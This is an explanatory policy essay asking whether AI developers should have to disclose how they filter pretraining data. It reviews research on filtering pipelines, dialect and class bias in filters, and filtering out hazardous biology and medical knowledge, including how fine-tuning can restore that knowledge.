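# Should AI developers be required to disclose how they filter pretraining data?

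## What filtering is and what a disclosure could contain

Pretraining data filtering means removing unwanted documents from a collection of text before training an AI model on it. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from web pages, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers discard most of the web text they gather, and each developer sets its own rules for what to remove. A few publish those rules in full, while others describe them in a sentence or not at all. The European Union and California already require developers to publish some information about training data. The policy question is whether the law should make developers disclose how they filter that data, and if so, to whom and in what detail.

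Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The model's internal numbers start out random. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts them slightly to make the model assign a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can write grammatical sentences, recall facts and complete computer programs. Reflection AI, an American company, pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). No staff could read that much text, so programs do nearly all of the work of selecting what to include.

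### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a crawler, a program that copies web pages, has saved a thread from a beekeeping forum in which people argue about how to treat mites. Most developers then run a series of steps, in roughly the same order, that determine whether a model learns from the thread.

Developers usually start by checking the forum's address against a blocklist, a list of words or websites that triggers removal. The developers of ELMOD, a small German-language model, used a public list of websites in categories such as adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news (*From Data to Device*, 2026). Other blocklists match words within the address, so their exact rules matter. For example, a rule against "sex" that also matches parts of words will remove a site called essexbeekeepers.

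Next, a program extracts the text, stripping out menus, advertisements and page code. This step also removes documents. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, shrank from 3.44 billion documents after address checks to 1.7 billion after extraction. Reflection AI wrote its own extraction program because the public ones often corrupt or drop formulas and code.

A small classifier then estimates which language the page is in. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the Allen Institute for AI kept a web page only if it scored at least 0.65 for English (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). By contrast, the Swiss universities that built Apertus kept text in 1,811 languages (*Apertus*, 2025).

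Rule-based checks account for most of what is removed. The Olmo 3 team dropped pages that were very short or very long, had too few letters and digits, or repeated themselves. It deleted lines containing stock phrases such as "read more..." and discarded any page with fewer than five sentences, or where a fifth or more of the sentences were questionable (because they had many capitalised words, for instance). The mite thread passes if its three contributors wrote enough, but a thread of four sentences is discarded even if they are excellent.

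Such rules suit ordinary prose. Reflection AI tested a widely used set, at the standard settings, on technical web pages it had decided to keep. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each technical field. The company instead wrote separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English.

The next step is to remove duplicates, which build up because crawlers return to the same forum year after year and other sites copy its threads. The Olmo 3 team first removed exact copies. It then looked for near-copies, defined as pairs of pages that share about 80% of their short word sequences, and kept the most recently crawled version. Finally, it cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection.

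Ettinger and colleagues counted the documents lost at each step. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collected between 2013 and 2024. The right-hand column below is calculated from their counts.

| Step | Removed, as a share of all starting documents | Removed, as a share of documents reaching the step |
|---|---|---|
| Address rules | 0.9% | 1% |
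| Length rules | 40.4% | 41% |
| Symbol rules | 22.1% | 38% |
| Repetition within a page | 12.5% | 34% |
| Line rules | 2.8% | 12% |
| English check | 2.4% | 11% |
| Sentence rules | 3.7% | 19% |
| Exact duplicates | 10.3% | 67% |
| Near-duplicates | 1.2% | 23% |
| Repeated passages | under 0.1% | 1% |

About 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4% of the original number. The two columns differ because a page that breaks several rules counts only toward the first rule that removes it. The English check removed one in nine of the pages that reached it, but its figure in the first column is small because it ran after five other sets of rules. A removal rate (the share of documents, or of one kind of document, that a filter removes) therefore means little unless the reader knows where in the sequence the filter ran.

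A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores the surviving pages for usefulness. The developer picks a cut-off score and removes the pages below it. What "useful" means depends on the examples that the developer trained the classifier on. The Olmo 3 team's good examples were simple explanations written by Reddit users, conversations with chatbots and a public set of instructions with answers, and its bad examples were a sample of general web text. The mite thread therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer to a question. The team also sorted pages into 24 topics and dropped the lowest-scoring 40% within each, so a page on hobbies was compared only with other pages on hobbies.

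Readers can't tell which pages a developer keeps from the statement "we filter for quality," because two quality classifiers can disagree badly. Reflection AI tested two popular public ones on a small set of pages that its staff had hand-picked as clearly good or clearly bad. One ranked a good page above a bad page about 65% of the time and the other about 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The company chose hard pages and used its own idea of what counts as good, so the result doesn't show that the public classifiers are useless.

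Other filters remove material that a developer doesn't want, however well written it is. The usual example is toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports and identified eight kinds of methods for excluding harmful content, including word lists, website blocklists, toxicity classifiers and human review. The best-known word list marks a sentence as toxic if it contains a single listed word, whatever the sentence is about. The Apertus team trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each, so the share removed was the same however much toxic text a language contained.

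Developers can mask personal information within a document or remove the whole document. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, so a beekeeping thread about mites would stay in the data with a beekeeper's email address blanked out. For its collection of PDF files, the Olmo 3 team removed whole documents, using two language models to assess what personal details a file contained and whether the author meant that type of file for the public. This rule keeps a conference paper that names its author's employer but removes a bank statement. The step removed 4.9% of the files.

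Developers can use the same tools (blocklists, word lists and classifiers) to filter illegal material, such as images or descriptions of child sexual abuse, and hazardous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. The mite thread might trigger a hazard filter if its contributors discuss pesticides in enough chemical detail.

Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of its English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. For the next release, described in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying opt-outs to a large dataset of web pages with images. Dropping the sites on their exclusion list removed roughly 2% of the dataset, while keeping only sites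 that appeared in a database of robots.txt files would have removed roughly 96%. A developer using either method could truthfully say that it respects opt-outs.

Last, developers remove questions that appear in the benchmarks they will use to test the model, since a model that has memorised the answers would score too well. Reflection AI removes a document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in any test item. If one beekeeper had pasted in an exam question about mites, that alone could cause the whole thread to be removed.

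A developer does not have to do all of this filtering itself. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model whose developer, Engineering Group, relied on the filtering already done by the creators of the public datasets it used. The company added one filter of its own, which scores each record for copyright risk and drops those above a cut-off. A full account of how its pretraining data was filtered would have to draw on what the creators of six public datasets recorded about their own filters.

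### Where filtering ends

Filtering means deciding which collected documents, or parts of them, to remove before training. Several related decisions have similar effects, and anyone writing a legal definition would have to choose which of them to include.

Developers exclude some data before any filtering, when they choose which sources to collect. The Apertus 1.5 team, for instance, left out datasets whose licences forbid commercial use.

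After filtering, a developer chooses the data mixture, the proportions in which it uses the remaining sources. A disclosure rule that covered only filters would miss these choices. One set of educational English web pages made up 52% of Engineering Group's first training stage and 21% of its third. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would work best, and raised the share of science and software pages. It also repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. Its final mixture contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original crawl, and it would be hard to say how much of the loss after deduplication came from filtering and how much from mixing. The effect of mixing is clearer in Beam. Reflection AI had 1.67 trillion tokens of non-English web text left after filtering and trained on 1.19 trillion,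 so more than a quarter of the text that had passed every filter went unused. It trained on most of the code more than once.

Some developers use a model to rewrite text instead of removing it. The Olmo 3 team used the language model Qwen3 to rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages as 5.6 billion tokens of tidier exposition. This removed the original wording from that part of the data, although it isn't filtering in the usual sense.

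Post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, changes how the model responds but doesn't change the pretraining text. From the outside, its effects can look like those of filtering. OpenAI's (2025) overview of its privacy measures lists both a tool that masks personal information before training and later training that teaches the model to decline requests for such information. Someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number and doesn't get it can't tell which measure was responsible.

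### What a disclosure could contain, and who could receive it

A developer can describe the same filter at very different depths. From least to most revealing, it could disclose:

1. That the filter exists.
2. Its purpose. OpenAI writes that it excludes websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material.
3. Its method, such as a word list, a set of rules or a classifier. Google's report on its Gemma model, as Stranisci and Hardmeier quote it, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers", which gets about this far.
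4. Its cut-off and removal rate. For a small test corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives a language cut-off of 0.65 and a removal rate of 4.00%.
5. The classifier or blocklist itself. The Allen Institute for AI has released its quality classifier and the Apertus team its toxicity classifiers, so the owner of the beekeeping forum could run them on the mite thread and read off the scores.
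6. Samples of what the filter removed, or all of it. Stranisci and Hardmeier point to C4, a web corpus that exists in a filtered and an unfiltered version. Anyone can compare the two and find the missing pages.

The order is rough. A layperson would learn more from a few hundred removed pages than from a file of classifier weights (the numbers that make up the classifier), while an engineer at a rival company would probably prefer the weights. A developer can also disclose more about some filters than others. Reflection AI, for example, states its rule for benchmark questions, including the exact percentage, but keeps its text-extraction program proprietary.

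Who receives a disclosure is a separate choice. Publication reaches everyone, including journalists, researchers, website owners and competitors. A narrower rule could reserve some details for downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own products. A company planning to sell its product to clinics, for example, might want to know if the model's developer had filtered out most medical slang. A regulator could receive more detail than the public or downstream providers and keep it confidential. Appointed auditors could examine the filtering even more closely without removing any material, for example by running test documents through a classifier on the developer's own computers.

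A single requirement can combine these. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) comes with a documentation form, whose introduction appears in *AI Act Documents*. The form marks each item for downstream providers, national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, companies that sign the code give the AI Office the items it needs on request.

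### The argument for a requirement

The case for making disclosure compulsory rests on five premises.

1. Filters shape behaviour. What a developer removes before pretraining changes what the model knows, whose language it handles well and how it acts, and enough of the change survives post-training to matter to the people who use the finished product.
2. Outsiders cannot learn this well enough by other means. Testing the finished model, or reading about its sources and post-training, leaves users, researchers and regulators without something important that knowledge of the filters would give them.
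3. A feasible disclosure would let them anticipate behaviour. At some level of detail that developers could supply at reasonable cost, a competent reader could predict things about the model that the same reader could not have predicted before.
4. Disclosures would be truthful and used. Developers would report what they really did, someone could catch them if they didn't, and at least some recipients would choose, build, test or regulate differently as a result.
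5. The gain outweighs the cost to secrets and security. Whatever recipients gain is worth more than what developers lose when competitors learn their methods, and more than the harm that could follow if people with bad intentions learned what a filter catches and what it misses.

The argument needs all five premises, but they don't have to hold for every filter and every recipient at once. Someone might accept the fifth for showing a toxicity classifier to an auditor but reject it for publishing a list of the weapons-related documents that a developer removed. More detail also makes the third premise easier to satisfy and the fifth harder.

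## What filters reveal about a model's biases

A filter can have an unremarkable overall removal rate and still remove one group's writing at a much higher rate than everyone else's. Suppose a developer collects 1,000,000 web pages, 10% of them in a dialect called B. A skewed filter that removes 40% of the pages in B and 10% of the rest removes 130,000 pages in total, the same number as a neutral filter that removes 13% of both.

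| | Before filtering | After the skewed filter | After the neutral filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in B | 100,000 | 60,000 | 87,000 |
| Other pages | 900,000 | 810,000 | 783,000 |
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 870,000 | 870,000 |
| B's share | 10% | 6.9% | 10% |

Both filters remove 13% of pages overall, so readers need more than that figure, such as the removal rate for each dialect, to tell them apart. The overall rate is even less informative about small groups. If B made up 0.1% of the pages, a filter that removed every page in B and 10% of the rest would remove 10.09% of pages overall.

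Researchers have good evidence that real filters are skewed like this, but much less that the skew biases the trained models. The case for disclosure depends on showing both.

### Whose writing the filters remove

The C4 corpus is drawn from English web pages crawled in April 2019. Its creators removed every page that contained a word on a public blocklist of obscene terms, which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The blocklist had cut the collection by just under 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The researchers then used a classifier to estimate each document's American dialect from its wording. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled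 Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

Much of what the blocklist removed was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters and found that only 16, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of these pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages removed in this group were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to catch, but its creators had no reason to exclude a sizeable minority of them.

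The dialect figures are uncertain because the classifier often mislabels text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same classifier on C4 and asked three native speakers of African American English, all with a background in linguistics, to read some of the texts it had flagged. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that a classifier built on tweets associates with African American English. The true rate for the dialect could be higher or lower.

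C4 had little of the dialect even before the blocklist was applied. Deas and colleagues found that the classifier's label applied to 0.11% of documents before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. Most of the shortage therefore came from what the crawler had collected or what earlier filters had removed.

Replacing crude word lists with modern classifiers may not remove bias against dialects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of pages in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. Those pages were about a third shorter, and many filters give short pages lower scores, so length may account for some of the gap.

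Class and geography also affect how filters score text, though less strongly. OpenAI trained a quality classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, scored higher, but each effect was small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices, and all the demographic factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election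 scored 35 points higher than those about food.

Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality to test whether it favored articles from richer schools because they were better written. News outlets with poor records for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, which question a candidate answered predicted the classifier's score much better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score below fan fiction. The classifier seems to have measured little beyond resemblance to its training examples.

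*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), the widest survey of this kind, covers 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page. The researchers used software to extract the creators' interests, occupations and locations from that page, then applied ten published filters, one at a time, to another page from each site. One filter, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, was a set of rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words. Its removal rates varied widely by topic and occupation, and less by region.

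| Sites grouped by | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Creator's occupation or role | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Some of these gaps probably do a language model little harm. Lucy and colleagues read pages from the heavily filtered topics and found lists of product names and specifications, on sites that had relied on pictures. The regional gap is more troubling, particularly for filters that are only supposed to check whether a page is in English. One of the four language detectors was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though every page had already passed a looser English check. This happened partly because the detectors mistook names of people, places and products for foreign words, and partly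 because some pages included a translation alongside the English. Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four detectors after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

Lucy and colleagues did not find evidence of every suspected bias. A country's wealth had no significant link to its pages' quality scores, and a job's prestige had only a small link to the scores of its holders' pages.

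Newer quality classifiers also favour certain subjects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials, then examined what two widely used public classifiers would keep. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rates pages for educational value, while the DCLM classifier rates them for similarity to a set of examples, mostly chatbot conversations. Both raised the share of pages about politics, health, history, and science and technology. DCLM kept far more pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu did, and more comment sections and creative writing. A developer's choice between the two therefore affects how much informal writing a model learns from.

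### What a reader could predict from a description

A short account of a filter's method is sometimes enough to predict its skew. Gururangan and colleagues correctly predicted that articles from wealthier and more urban schools would score higher, reasoning that these articles would be closer to the formal, professional writing the classifier had learned to recognise.

Other sensible guesses about filters have also been wrong. Lucy and colleagues found that filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals'. The Gopher rules, for instance, removed 28.3% and 25.9% respectively. They had expected filters to favour organisations, which can afford editors. In a test by Deas and colleagues, three filters did not mark down African American English, and two of those had used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Most people would expect a filter modelled on Wikipedia's formal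 style to mark it down.

Two filters that both use Wikipedia as their standard of good writing can score pages differently. Lucy and colleagues compared a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia articles with a filter that measures how predictable a page is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Across 50 topics, the two filters' average scores had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. The predictability filter correlated much more strongly (0.86) with a language detector, which does not measure quality. Readers who know only that a filter keeps text resembling Wikipedia therefore know little about whose pages it removes.

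They would learn more from removal rates by group. An experiment that Wettig and colleagues designed for another purpose suggests how much more. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on 29 billion tokens each and tested them on nine benchmarks. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the average score from 51.6% to 54.2%. They then picked pages at random, matching only the proportions of topics and formats in the classifier's selection. The resulting model scored 53.8%, recovering 84% of the gain. For DCLM, the same procedure recovered only 35%.

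So a table of topics and formats would capture most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's effect on these scores, and about a third of DCLM's. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, not bias. It is unclear how much readers could learn about a model's biases from a similar table by dialect or region.

Such a table also requires the developer to sort pages into groups, which is easy to do by topic but hard to do by who wrote them. Lucy and colleagues left out race and gender because few website owners state them and guessing can lead to mistakes. A developer that published removal rates by dialect would probably rely on an automatic classifier like the one whose labels the native speakers often rejected.

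Releasing the filter itself avoids this problem, because outsiders can run it on texts whose origins they already know. Gururangan and colleagues did much the same with the school newspapers. They could do this only because OpenAI had described its classifier in enough detail for them to rebuild it. Lucy and colleagues likewise studied only filters with adequate documentation.

### From skewed data to a skewed model

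None of the studies of dialect, class and region involved training a model to find out whether the missing pages made any difference. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on such data will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because models generally do better on the kinds of text they have seen more of. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in the filter and compare how they behave.

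Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind for toxicity and quality filters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. For toxicity, they used Perspective, a tool that scores text for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups. They removed documents that scored above a cut-off, and tried five cut-offs.

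Stricter toxicity filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text in response to prompts, including prompts designed to draw out biased remarks about gender, race and religion. The same models were worse at recognising toxic text written by others, a skill needed for moderating hate speech. The models best at this came from the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Under the toxicity filter, performance on general question-answering also fell, by 2.7% on average at the strictest cut-off, which removed 39% of the data. Some of that fall may be due to having less training data.

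Removing the 9% of documents that the quality filter scored lowest improved question-answering by 2.5% on average, but quality filtering also made the models more likely to write toxic text. Longpre and colleagues had measured the documents beforehand and found little difference in toxicity between those the filter rated high and those it rated low, so a reader of those measurements would have predicted no change. Removing the highest-rated documents also raised toxic output, and the researchers could not explain the pattern by quality scores alone. They concluded that the effects of filtering cannot be predicted from the characteristics of the text.

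These experiments are the best evidence here that filters shape behaviour. They also suggest that readers could not work out a filter's effect from a disclosure. An expert who knew the filter, its cut-off and the measured properties of the data would still have had to train a model to see how its behaviour changed.

Longpre and colleagues didn't measure how well their models handled different dialects. They cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, which found that methods of reducing toxic output, including data filtering, made models worse at predicting text from under-represented groups. This effect is closer to the harm that concerned Dodge and colleagues.

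Other researchers have compared existing models with their training data, which takes less computing but gives weaker evidence about causes. Dodge and colleagues took a question-answering model pretrained on C4 and gave it 294,000 questions that each required a choice between two people of different ethnicities. One asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model's answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so a filter that favoured one outlet over the other could plausibly change the gap in the training data. The researchers noted that they had not shown that the text caused the model's bias.

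The match between data and model looks closest in politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of the models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The researchers also scored the documents and the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its data was 0.88.

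However, readers can learn almost nothing about filtering from that number. The pretraining datasets came from different developers with different filters, yet their positions on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo 3's answers would probably match Falcon 2's data nearly as well as they match Olmo 3's own data. Ceron and colleagues infer that curation has little effect on a dataset's overall political direction, although it may affect how strongly the documents lean to one side on some issues, notably economic and foreign policy. If so, a reader could predict that a model will lean left without knowing anything about its filters.

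National varieties of English raise a similar difficulty. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared American and British usage in six pretraining datasets, using 1,813 pairs of matching words and spellings and a broader measure of grammar and phrasing. On the broader measure, 72% to 80% of the text leaned American. The models tested also wrote American English by default, and sometimes did so even when asked for British English. But the study measured the datasets as published, after filtering. The web may contain more American English to begin with, and we would need the removal rates for each variety to tell whether the filters had made the imbalance worse.

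### Post-training and reweighting

A filter may leave a pretrained model with a bias, but most people only use the model after post-training, which could remove that bias or add a larger one. In either case, users who read about the filters would learn about a model they never use.

Longpre and colleagues trained each of their models further on the task it would be tested on. The differences between filters shrank but did not disappear. This offers supporters of disclosure some reassurance, but today's assistants receive much more extensive post-training than a small model taught to answer one type of question.

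Olmo 3 offers a more recent case, since its developer published the data and intermediate versions of the model. Ceron and colleagues found that the model's answers favored the same side on the policy issues before and after post-training, so the direction of its political lean was set before post-training. The post-training data was far more lopsided than anything in pretraining, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to one in one dataset and 4.5 to one in another. That data is probably the first place to look for an explanation of how firm an assistant's political positions are. Nayeem and Rafiei likewise found that American English was dominant in all 21 post-training datasets they examined.

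*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that multiple audits have found dialect bias even in models whose developers had trained them to behave well. Post-training evidently doesn't always remove the bias. But the audits can't show where it came from, and some are flawed. For example, auditors have used a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with versions that crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. The workers had instructions to change the formality as well as the dialect, so a model that treats the two versions differently may be reacting to slang rather than dialect.

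Auditors are building better tests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces a dataset of naturally occurring text that native speakers have checked, along with a way to reduce dialect bias by adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs. An engineer could apply such a correction without knowing what the pretraining filters removed, so fixing a bias does not require disclosure. Disclosure might still help people suspect a bias before anyone runs an audit.

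Developers can also compensate before training starts by changing the data mixture. In the invented example, the skewed filter left 60,000 pages in dialect B. Using each page 1.5 times on average would restore B to 10% of the data, and the published removal rate of 40% would then make the loss look worse than it was. Wettig and colleagues showed how much such adjustments can matter, though they adjusted topics and formats, not the shares of social groups. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier lowered a model's score from 57.5% to 56.0%. When the researchers kept the classifier but also changed the proportions of topics and formats, the score rose to 62.5%. A reader who knew only about the filter would have wrongly expected the model to do worse on this test.

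Repeating the pages that survive a filter can't restore what was distinctive about the pages it removed. In the version of C4 without the blocklist, the feature of African American English that Deas and colleagues detected most often was a missing form of "to be", as in "he running". This feature was far less common in the pages that survived the blocklist. The researchers suggest that the losses may fall unevenly on speakers from different regions and classes. A developer that repeated the surviving pages would restore the dialect's share of the data, but this part of its grammar would remain scarce. Outsiders could notice such a loss only if the developer disclosed removal rates, each group's share of the final mixture, and samples of the removed pages.

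## What filters reveal about a model's capabilities and conduct

A filter's effect on knowledge should be easier to predict than its effect on bias. Bias can come from millions of ordinary pages, whereas a model is unlikely to know a laboratory protocol if its developer has removed every page that describes it. The evidence is also better, because several teams have pretrained matched models with and without a filter, an experiment that was missing for dialect. Readers who knew only which subject a developer had filtered out would usually have been right to guess that the model knew less about it, but they would have done badly at guessing how much less or how the filter changed the model's behavior.

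### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed public experiment on filtering. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to prevent some of them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless facts from the same fields, such as virology and gene editing.

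Their strictest filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which they had a language model extract from scientific papers. They removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. The list was broad and included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". In a test on labelled documents, including ordinary web pages, the filter caught 98% of the documents on the target subjects, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

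| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, with four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Biology, with no options shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies |

For the second test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, without listing the answers in the question. The filter eliminated the model's entire advantage over guessing on that test, but only 42% of its advantage when the question listed the answers. Someone who knew only the filter's subject would have correctly predicted that the model would be worse at this kind of biology and about as good at everything else.

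More detail about the filter would have added little here. O'Brien and colleagues tried four versions, which differed in whether a classifier rechecked the documents flagged by a blocklist in each of two training stages. Models trained with the four versions averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on the two biology tests, compared with 39.7% without filtering. But all four versions were strict. The team also released a model that used a much higher classifier cut-off. Its filter removed 2.02% of the documents in the second stage, compared with 4.96% for a strict version of the same design. A developer could describe both filters as "a blocklist followed by a classifier" without revealing this difference.

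*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and removing the highest-scoring documents lowered the model's accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on other tests. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained, which is probably more than most people would expect on hearing that a company had filtered out weapons material. The unfiltered model was already weak on the subject, and Anthropic disclosed only that it was of "medium" size, so the result is a poor guide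 to how the filter would affect a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy score can mislead readers about how well it filters pretraining data. They tested several classifiers on synthetic documents written by language models. The best, a large model with written instructions on what counts as harmful, scored 0.96 out of 1, against 0.94 for the small classifier. Running it on all the data would have taken too much compute, so they tried adding it as a second step after the small one. Models pretrained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, so the combined filter had failed. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

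In other cases, a filter's design matters a great deal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills. For the token filter, a classifier marked medical words and phrases. In the stricter version, the researchers replaced each marked token with a blank and did not train the model to predict it. A page about genetically modified crops might lose a phrase about hepatitis B but keep the rest.

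An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as Rathi and Radford's largest document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the training computing. It could match their largest model trained with token removal using less than one seven-thousandth. Both filters had a greater effect on larger models. The researchers then trained the largest models to answer multiple-choice questions, and the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, so the loss of knowledge survived at least this light form of post-training. A developer could truthfully say "We remove medical content" about either filter, so a reader would need to know which one the developer had used.

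Even a full list of what a developer removed may not show which abilities a model has lost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Biologists use such models to design proteins, and someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. After filtering, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and equally good on other proteins. But most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss. The correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes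 influenza. A regulator who knew only that all viral proteins had been removed would have badly underestimated what this model could do with influenza.

### What filtering does not prevent

A model can use information it never saw in training if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An assistant that can search the web can therefore make up for some of what a filter removed. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search without the assistant, which limits how much the assistant adds. A reader who knew what the filter removed would still not know how well the model reasons over documents that a user supplies.

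Filtering also doesn't stop people from teaching a model the missing material. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant biology. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had only received safeguards after pretraining. The protection is still cheap to remove. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The text may be harder to obtain, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. Maiwald and colleagues also restored nearly all of the protein models' lost performance, with computing costs of no more than about $80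 even for the largest model.

Estimates of how long a filter's effect lasts depend heavily on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested medical filters like Rathi and Radford's on models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. After document filtering, their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. O'Brien and colleagues had used 3,000 times as much. One likely reason is that a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer difficult questions. Readers therefore can't learn much from a developer's claim that filtering makes a model "tamper-resistant" unless they know how the developer tested it.

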